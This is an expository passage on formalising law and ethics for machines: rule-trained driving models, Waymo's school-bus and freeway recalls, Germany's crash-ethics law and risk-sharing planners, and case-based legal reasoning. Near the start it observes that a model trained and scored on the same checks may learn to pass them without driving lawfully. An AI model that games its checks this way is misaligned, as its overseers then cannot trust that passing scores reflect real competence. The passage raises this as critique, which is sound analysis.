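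On about 3,600 test images, the best version of the method raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The most important change was in the cases where the model had to give way. It failed to slow down in all of them before the second round of training, and passed all of them afterwards. These cases were so rare that the model had passed 92.9% of the checks despite failing them all. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%, so the rules had corrected a fault that the model probably learned from the driver it imitated.

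The model improved least on following distance. Its score on that check implies that violations fell only from about 13% to 10% of the images in which the rule applied. Dagda and colleagues elsewhere give a final violation rate of 5.9%, presumably counted over a larger set of images. That rate rose to 8.0% when they left this rule out of the training. They think the task is harder because the right gap changes with what other drivers do.

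The same checks were used to train and score the model, so the results show that it learned to pass them, but not necessarily that it learned to drive lawfully. The check on giving way, for example, requires only that the car start to slow down, so a car that braked gently and then drove over the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass. The test also used recorded scenes, so the model's driving never affected what happened next. Once trained, the network does not use the rules while it drives.

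Dagda and colleagues describe the thresholds as their own numerical interpretation and report no review by a lawyer. A lawyer would probably have objected that the program records a violation whether a Highway Code rule says "must" or "should". The Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. Ignoring the advice is not itself an offence, though a court may take the advice into account.

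## Robotaxis at school buses and police-controlled junctions

In Texas, drivers who approach a stopped school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. This rule is far less vague than "can safely overtake", and a programmer could write it in three lines. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, still broke it repeatedly during the 2025–26 school year.

There is no public evidence that Waymo's software reasons about law or ethics in a formal logic, so its failures are not evidence against symbolic systems in particular. But Waymo's cars had trouble recognising the facts, noticing when an exception applied and acting correctly on the result, and any car that follows an encoded rule has to do all three.

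### The school-bus violations

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo car drove past a bus with its stop arm out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo car that had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

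The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) recounts that in one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

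The Austin school district told NHTSA about five violations in November that came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but the district reported another violation on 1 December. By late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

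On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

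Waymo may well have solved the problem by the spring, but citations are weak evidence of this because the period includes the summer holidays and a car can break the law without receiving one. Popular Science reports that when police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, they issued no ticket because their citation books had no box for "robot". California has since let police file a "notice of noncompliance" against a driverless car, which carries no fine but can count against the company's permit.

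### Acting on the rule

Waymo explained the original fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

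Written as defeasible rules, the two duties would look like this:

```
r1:  a school bus ahead is showing its stop signals
     =>  O(stay stopped)
r2:  the car is in the way of a priority vehicle
     =>  O(move out of the way)
r1 outranks r2
```

As Waymo describes the fix, its updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

This is the Waymo failure that a better formalisation could most clearly fix. With the ranking in place, the duty to stay stopped would take priority even if the software wrongly predicted that the car was blocking the bus. A model checker could also have found the conflict before the release by searching for situations in which both rules apply. Somebody would still have to decide whether the ranking should hold when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. Keeping the car still is probably right while children are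 crossing, but less obviously so once they are all on the bus.

This fault cannot explain all the violations. Atlanta's count began in May, months before the August release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and violations continued after the fix.

### Recognising the facts

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a later case with a different problem. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

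The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and there was no crash.

The prompt repeats the condition of r1 almost word for word. Once the system accepted the answer "No", r1 would no longer have applied, even if it had been ranked above every other rule.

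Better rules could still help by setting how much evidence the car needs before it moves. For example, a rule could keep the car stopped until its own cameras showed the stop arms folded in, whatever the remote worker answered. This would work like Queensland's ban on overtaking, which holds until the program establishes that the road is clear. However, the car might then block the road if a stop arm jammed or the camera was dirty. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria that the system or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

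Waymo also tried to improve recognition. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a statement in which the company told an Austin television station that it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns.

Recognition failures are harder to tell from ranking failures on freeways. In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, and seven more entered lanes with active construction near San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

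Wrongly ordered rules and classification errors need different repairs. A programmer can correct the order by moving one rule above another, but this won't help a car whose software classifies a closed lane as open. If the car uses explicit rules, investigators could identify the cause from its log.

After Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer, the same kind of incident happened again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, all without a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

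In the meantime, Waymo relies on a much cruder rule, "do not use freeways". A car can obey that with little more than a map, whereas "do not enter a closed lane" requires it to interpret cones, signs and parked lorries. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, that Waymo stop operating while students were using the buses, which would have needed only a timetable. Waymo declined because, according to the district's police chief, it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Such crude rules are easy to apply correctly, but they rule out many trips that would have been safe.

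### Knowing that an exception applies

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, about junctions where a person directs traffic. An officer's signal there overrides the traffic lights, just as the road worker's wave overrode the duty to stop at the crossing.

The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the filing, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline and reports that Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

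The car had obeyed the exception at first. One possible explanation for what followed is that the software treated the officer's order as lasting only while the officer was in view. An explicit rule could easily have the same fault:

```
IF    an officer is signalling the car to stop
THEN  the car must stay stopped, whatever the lights show
```

When a lorry hides the officer, the program can no longer establish the first line, so the exception lapses and the ordinary rules apply again. With temporal logic's past operators, a programmer can write a better version:

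```
IF    an officer has signalled the car to stop
AND   no officer has signalled it to go since then
THEN  the car must stay stopped, whatever the lights show
```

This rule would have kept the car in place on 8 May, but it would also keep the car there indefinitely if the officer left without waving it on. The programmer therefore has to add a condition for the end of police control, and the car then has to recognise whether the officer has left or is standing behind a lorry.

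Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises further cases in which someone who is not a police officer might wave the car through a red light, or an officer might direct it onto a freeway, where it is not allowed to go. A programmer could settle the freeway case with a priority rule, once somebody had decided whether an officer's instruction outranks the ban. The red-light case is harder because the car would have to judge from someone's appearance and behaviour whether they had the authority to direct traffic.

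Sometimes the police give no signal that could be written into a rule in advance. In November, a Waymo on a California freeway came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan was confused by such a roadblock the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, on the common-sense assumption that the officer did not want to be overtaken.

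A programmer can write a rule against overtaking a weaving patrol car, but only after learning that rolling roadblocks exist. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people improvise with nods and waves when the normal order breaks down, and expects companies to deal with such cases one recall at a time. A more general rule, such as "do what the police appear to want", would cover more of these cases in advance, but its predicate would be at least as hard to tie to observable facts as "good character" in the nationality program.

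### The violations and the crash record

None of the reported school-bus violations caused a collision, and Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they had driven 170 million miles without a human at the wheel and were providing more than half a million trips a week. In December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to NPR, independent analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

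Robotaxis can be safer than human drivers even when they hit someone. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo struck her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the impact had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had with a human driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driving appropriately for a school zone at drop-off time, since a slower car might not have hit her at all.

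Waymo compared its cars' record at school buses with that of Austin's human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's cars committed about two dozen in roughly the first half of the school year, or about 50 a year at that rate. The comparison means little without knowing what share of the vehicles that encountered the district's buses were Waymo's. On those figures, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if that share was more than about one in 200.

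The crash record cannot settle the matter either. Many people pass stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so a car could do it often and still have an excellent record. A person who misjudges school buses is only one driver, whereas the August release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars. But Waymo could remove the fault from all of them within two weeks, much faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 people.

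## Germany's law on unavoidable crashes and a planner that shares risk

Even a self-driving car that recognises everything around it and ranks its duties correctly will sometimes be unable to avoid crashing. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. A human driver has to decide on the spot, but a programmer has settled months or years earlier how a self-driving car will choose between crashes. Governments therefore have time to regulate the choice, as Germany did in 2021.

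### Twenty rules from an ethics commission

The German law adopted rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had drafted for the transport minister. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission.

The commission wanted manufacturers above all to build cars that drive defensively and so rarely get into dilemmas. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The members recognized that this ranking could lead to bad outcomes, since damaging a road tanker might cause an oil spill and damaging the power grid might black out a city. They adopted it anyway because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to do the most good in most cases.

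Choices between people were harder for the commission. One rule forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under it. The commission reasoned that nobody knows before a car sets off whom it might hit. A program that lowers everyone's risk equally is therefore in everybody's interest, including the people it eventually harms, much as compulsory vaccination can be in the interest of the few whom the vaccine injures. But once the car faces particular people, it must not sacrifice one of them to save several others. Here the commission followed a 2006 judgment on a law about hijacked aircraft, in which the Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims.

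A programmer can't easily apply this distinction, because all the programming happens before the car sets off. The same code that reduces injuries on average can, in a particular crash, steer the car towards one cyclist instead of two pedestrians. The commission also failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. Requiring the car to take the course in which the fewest people would die seemed reasonable to the members, but they recorded that the discussion was unfinished and recommended further study.

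### Section 1e and what it leaves open

The government's bill of 2021, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. It became law the same year and added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under that section, a driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. In simplified form, the system must follow two further rules:

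```
IF    harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable
THEN  take account of their importance, with human life first

IF    danger to one human life or another is unavoidable
THEN  do not weigh the lives by personal characteristics
```

The section does not repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, so it leaves open whether a car may consider how many people each option would harm. A car that always steered towards the smaller group would not be weighing anyone's personal characteristics, but a court might still object on the constitutional grounds that the commission cited.

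The law also doesn't specify how to weigh probabilities. In another of Goodall's examples, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but avoids any crash if the bus driver corrects in time. Every option endangers human life, and the choice doesn't involve anyone's age or sex. The programmer must still decide how to compare a certain moderate crash with a small chance of escape, and whether the number of people on the bus matters.

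Whether a crash counts as "unavoidable" also depends on probability, because a car's software can only estimate what will happen. If the programmer counts any chance of death as a danger to life, the first rule becomes a lexicographic order, and the car would drive through a shop window to spare someone a one-in-a-million risk. If the programmer requires near certainty, the rule will hardly ever apply.

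### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich, start from these probabilities in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. A car exposes people to risk all the time, and they treat a dilemma as the extreme case of this. Goodall had already suggested multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and considered severity the morally difficult part. The Munich planner calculates risk separately for each road user, so it can also compare how different trajectories distribute the risk.

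The planner generates many candidate trajectories and calculates every road user's risk on each one. It then chooses a trajectory, follows it for one time step and starts again. A road user's risk, R, is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the expected harm, H. Since p and H change along the trajectory, the planner uses the highest value of p × H.

A neural network estimates p by predicting where other road users will probably go and how uncertain that is. H runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues based it on the probability of serious injury in American crash records. H depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist weighing 100 kg with the bicycle, the model calculates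 that the cyclist's speed changes suddenly by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model leaves out property damage, age and gender, in line with the German rules, so it assigns a frail person and an athlete the same harm from the same impact.

Four of the planner's five principles determine how much a given distribution of risk costs. For n people, with the formulas corrected as explained below, they are:

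```
Total risk      J_B = (R1 + ... + Rn) / n
Equality        J_E = average of |Ri − Rj| over all pairs
Worst-off       J_M = (largest Hi)^γ,  with γ at least 1
Responsibility  J_R = (r1·R1 + ... + rn·Rn) / n,  with each r below 1

Risk cost = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R
```

Each w is a weight. Equality can't be used alone, because a plan that puts everyone in the same grave danger would rank above one that puts one person in slight danger. The worst-off term measures the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

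The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to create it. A driver who breaks a traffic rule or is about to hit the vehicle in front gets a higher r. Drivers of heavy vehicles always get a small r because of the danger they bring to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that are certain to stop. They admit the planner cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

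The paper prints the last two formulas differently. The risk cost subtracts J_B instead of J_R, which would cancel total risk. The responsibility term also lacks the division by n. With three people and an r of 0.5, a responsible person's risk would then add a third of its value to the cost and subtract half, so endangering that person would lower the cost. The surrounding text contradicts both printed formulas, so a planner that used them would behave differently from the one the paper describes.

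The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a trajectory above this limit only if it has no better option. Below the limit, the planner also weighs comfort and progress, so the car may accept slightly more risk for a quicker trip. The planner considers risk alone only in an emergency, when every trajectory is above the limit.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist while another car, carrying only its driver, approaches. Trajectory A passes close to the cyclist, with a small chance of a serious collision. Trajectory B leaves the cyclist plenty of room but comes close to the other car, with a larger chance of a minor collision. Assume that nobody in the self-driving car is hurt if it hits the cyclist, and that nobody is responsible for the danger.

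| | A: close to the cyclist | B: close to the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of collision | 1% | 6% |
| Harm if it happens | cyclist 0.6 | passenger 0.1, other driver 0.1 |
| Risk | cyclist 0.006 | passenger 0.006, other driver 0.006 |
| Total-risk cost (J_B) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Equality cost (J_E) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Largest harm | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A has the lower total risk, B is better for the worst-off person, and the two are tied on equality. With equal weights and γ set to 1, A scores 0.606 and B scores 0.108, so the car takes B, the option with the lower score. Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence here, because the worst-off term dominates by ignoring the low probabilities that make the other terms small. To reverse the choice by changing the weights, the programmer would have to make w_M less than 1/250 of w_B.

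The exponent γ is meant to shrink the worst-off term, but here it changes the car's choice only when it is large. If γ is 12, the car still takes B by a narrow margin, and if γ is 13, it takes A. Hardly anyone could say which of those numbers is more just. The maximum acceptable risk is much easier to discuss. If it were 0.005, both trajectories would exceed it and the car would have to stay behind the cyclist.

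### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Their ethical planner used equal weights, a "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

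The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk exposed every group to less of it than the planner that ignored it. The car itself faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car faced much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants, since a collision hurts them more.

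The simulated crashes give weaker support, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk estimates and to the small number of crashes. But the lower risks are also model estimates, which the planner was built to minimise, so the crashes were the more independent test.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) soon questioned the principles too, in a reply in the same journal titled *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the published objection: the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other. The overtaking example supports the second point. A weighted sum can settle such conflicts, but defending the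 result requires defending the weights.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. For example, the car might overtake a slower one through that car's blind spot and cut in ahead. The self-driving car may calculate little risk because it has a precise plan, but the other driver is taken by surprise. They also say that the planner doesn't account for differences in how badly each party would be hurt. This second criticism seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula depends on mass and on whether someone is inside a vehicle.

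Their own planner estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. They tested it in 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging lanes and on an American highway, and compared three settings, in which the car minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only other people worked worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently protecting others much better. The car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger one.

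These figures again come from the planner's own risk estimates, and the other vehicles did not react. The researchers also had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because models that could estimate this are at an early stage.

### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way to divide protection, called Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a moral claim on how the car behaves, some stronger than others. A pedestrian's claim to safety may be stronger than a passenger's if the pedestrian would be injured more severely. The car tries to satisfy as many claims as possible, in proportion to their strength, and acts on the strongest when they conflict.

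In the overtaking example, the cyclist's claim would probably be stronger than the passenger's, which favours trajectory B. But Evans and colleagues also let the car favour its passengers to some extent, because passengers are likely to expect their own car to protect them and their families. Being a passenger can therefore strengthen a claim without overriding everyone else's. If the designer gave this factor enough weight, the car would take trajectory A, past the cyclist.

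The Munich planner counts everyone's risk equally unless someone is partly responsible for it, whereas Ethical Valence Theory lets designers favour a group from the start but does not specify which one. Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and offer its settings, or "moral profiles", to help regulators examine the consequences of different moral positions. Some of the same researchers later argued in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that no such machine makes moral decisions.

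German law would restrict the choice of profile. Favouring the young would break section 1e, though favouring passengers might not, since being a passenger is a role and hardly a personal characteristic. The commission held that nobody has a duty to die for others, so a car need not always put its passenger last. But it also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which should protect someone sitting outside a café from a car that swerves to save its passenger. It is less clear whether a cyclist in the next lane is "involved".

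### Who should choose the weights

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who buy or hire the cars. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, but they also consider individual choice important. These aims conflict, because a passenger who chooses a more selfish setting puts cyclists at risk without asking them.

The ethics commission had the opposite worry, that other people would make the choice for the passenger. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver could decide to take that risk, but if a programmer or the state has decided in advance, the passenger has no say over their own life or death. The children have no say in either case, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the passenger.

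Another possibility is to ask the public. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, the online survey whose answers Awad and colleagues used to learn rules. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that the survey had collected nearly 40 million data points from around the world by the time its main results appeared in 2018. For each pair of unavoidable crashes, respondents chose the one they preferred. Worldwide, they tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

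These preferences varied in strength between cultures. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and the preference for saving the larger number was stronger in more individualistic countries. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) adds that people tended to value a doctor's life above a homeless person's, and calls for a public framework of principles because no single set of preferences could serve everywhere. Section 1e forbids German cars to act on the preference for sparing the young, which is one of the three main preferences worldwide.

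LaCroix objects to using such dilemmas as benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. A month after the main results appeared, three of the survey's researchers proposed using its data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. A system that scores well against those data has matched average opinion, but LaCroix points out that using the score as a benchmark treats survey answers as moral facts. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion and double effect, and did not intend it as a test for machines.

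Real crashes often have little in common with these dilemmas. The self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never had to choose between victims. Its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her as she walked a bicycle in the street.

Defenders of ethical planning reply that a car distributes risk even when nothing goes wrong. The Bavarian research institute bidt gives the example of a car that raises a cyclist's risk of a collision by moving closer. A large fleet that passes cyclists slightly too closely will do so thousands of times a day. This is a good reason to care about the planner's weights, but it doesn't justify the survey, which asked whom a car should kill and didn't cover everyday trade-offs such as how long a passenger should wait behind a bicycle.

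Kirchmair and Paulo argue in a 2025 book that the public should help decide whom cars save, with moral theory and human rights as a check on its preferences. Hölzer (2025), reviewing the book in *Enter Technico*, prefers a much simpler rule that a car facing a crash should brake and not swerve. Philosophers have never agreed on why it should be permissible to redirect a danger towards someone else, and Hölzer thinks recommendations based on trolley cases are ill-suited to the technology. If cars only brake, no programmer has to choose a new victim. But Goodall notes that braking and swerving together is often more effective at motorway speeds, so the simpler rule may lead to more deaths. It also doesn't cover how much room to leave when overtaking.

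The maximum acceptable risk is the setting with the strongest case for a public decision. People outside the car bear much of that risk but cannot change the car's settings, and they can debate such a limit without learning what γ does. Governments already make similar decisions when they set speed limits.

### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Department for Transport took a less specific approach in *Automated vehicles* (2026). On 17 June 2026, it opened a consultation on ten draft safety principles that the transport secretary would use to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may go on the road. They include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and behaving predictably. The overall standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the department considers higher than that of an average driver.

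The sixth principle comes closest to the German rules. Under it, a car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and seek to minimise potential harm when safety risks occur. Under the seventh, it should take particular care around people such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. The draft does not rank the principles, specify whether life comes before property, or mention personal characteristics in a crash.

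A programmer would therefore have to decide what counts as "disproportionate". In tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a planner that minimised the average of the two risks raised the car's own risk by at most 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Most people would probably call that proportionate, but the draft gives no figure to compare it with.

The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show reliably whether they have met one, collision records are incomplete, and the results would arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. These objections to a target based on crash statistics are sound, but they apply less to a limit on the risk a planner may accept. A regulator could check such a limit in simulation before approval,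 though only as reliably as the planner estimates risk.

The department also left explainability out of the principles because it thought other parts of the regulations could deal with it better. As drafted, the principles would let a car pass if it drives well, even if nobody can explain how it weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time. The department promised to publish a summary of the responses and the government's reply.

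## Pierson v. Post and the values behind precedents

When written law doesn't rank competing aims, as Britain's draft principles don't, judges must choose between them case by case, and each decision guides later ones. Sergot and colleagues left this kind of reasoning out of their nationality program. Researchers who try to encode it have repeatedly used Pierson v. Post, a dispute over a dead fox, as an example.

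In December 1802, Lodowick Post was hunting with hounds on an uninhabited beach near Southampton, New York. The hounds were close behind a fox when Jesse Pierson, another local man, killed it and carried it off. Post sued, and a local justice ruled in his favour. In 1805 the state's highest court reversed the decision.

The majority held that a hunter gains a right to a wild animal only by catching, trapping or mortally wounding it, not by chasing it. Justice Daniel Tompkins relied mostly on old legal texts, going back to Justinian's *Institutes*, but added the practical reason that people would constantly quarrel and sue if seeing or chasing an animal were enough. Justice Brockholst Livingston dissented. Because foxes raided farms, he thought the law should encourage people to hunt them by protecting a hunter who was close to catching one.

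Judges Tompkins and Livingston accepted the same facts but disagreed because Tompkins put legal certainty first and Livingston put the reward of useful effort first. In 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner used this and other wild-animal cases to argue that a program that compares cases must also represent the purposes of the law. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, describe a considerable amount of later research as a response to that challenge. The fox case suits such research because it is short enough to encode completely and has a reasoned opinion on each side.

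### When a precedent binds

The first influential programs for comparing cases dealt with trade secrets. In these disputes, a company accuses somebody of misusing its confidential information. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented one such program, HYPO, in 1987, and its successor CATO described each case as a list of factors, the recurring facts that each favour one side. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) lists CATO's factors with the reason for each, including these four:

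| Factor | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | plaintiff | The plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect the secret |
| The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch jobs | plaintiff | The defendant used improper means |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | defendant | The plaintiff gave the property away |
| The employee being sued was the product's sole developer | defendant | Inventors should have rights in their inventions |

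Suppose a court has decided a case with the first three factors, and the plaintiff won. The philosopher John Horty worked out when such a precedent binds a later court. As Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, explain, a court contradicts the precedent if it rules the other way in a case that has at least the same factors for the earlier winner and no extra ones for the loser. Three new cases show how this works:

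| For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Must the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|
| agreement, bribe, security measures | disclosure | yes |
| agreement, bribe | disclosure, sole developer | no |
| agreement | disclosure | depends on the first court's reason |

In the second case, the court may still rule for the plaintiff, or it may distinguish the precedent by holding that the inventor's claim justifies a different outcome. The third case is weaker for the plaintiff than the precedent because there was no bribe. Under Horty's reason model, a refinement of the rule, the judge's stated reason also matters. If the first judge wrote that the agreement alone outweighed the disclosure, the plaintiff must win the third case too.

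Real judgments contain such rankings. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, cite a case against the Jack Daniel distillery in which an Alabama court ranked the plaintiff's security measures above the fact that others could easily have copied the information. They also point out that the method can let irrelevant distinctions affect the result. A single new factor for the losing side is enough to escape a precedent, however minor the factor is, and the program cannot measure its importance.

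### What a decision reveals about values

In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed attaching to each factor the value that a court would promote by ruling for the side the factor favours. A decision then shows both which factors won and which of the values behind them the court preferred. That preference can guide a court in a case with unfamiliar factors.

Here is a simplified version of their approach, with the fox and two English cases:

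| Case | For the pursuer | For the other side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson v. Post: a fox on an open beach | nothing | animal not caught (certainty) | other side |
| Keeble v. Hickeringill: a neighbour scares ducks away from a man's decoy pond | earning a living (useful effort), own land (property) | animals not caught (certainty) | pursuer |
| Young v. Hitchens: a rival takes fish from a fisherman's half-closed net | earning a living (useful effort) | animals not caught (certainty), also earning a living (useful effort) | other side |

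Keeble's victory shows that useful effort and property together outrank certainty, but not whether either alone does. At least two rankings fit all three decisions. In the first, useful effort outranks certainty, and Young lost because his rival was earning a living too. In the second, property outranks certainty, which outranks useful effort, and Young lost because he was not on his own property.

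Suppose a tourist in a speedboat takes fish from a professional fisherman's half-closed net. The fisherman wins under the first ranking and the tourist under the second. Bench-Capon and Sartor treated legal argument as a contest in which each side builds a theory of this kind that explains the past cases and supports its own claim.

### The fox in a theorem prover

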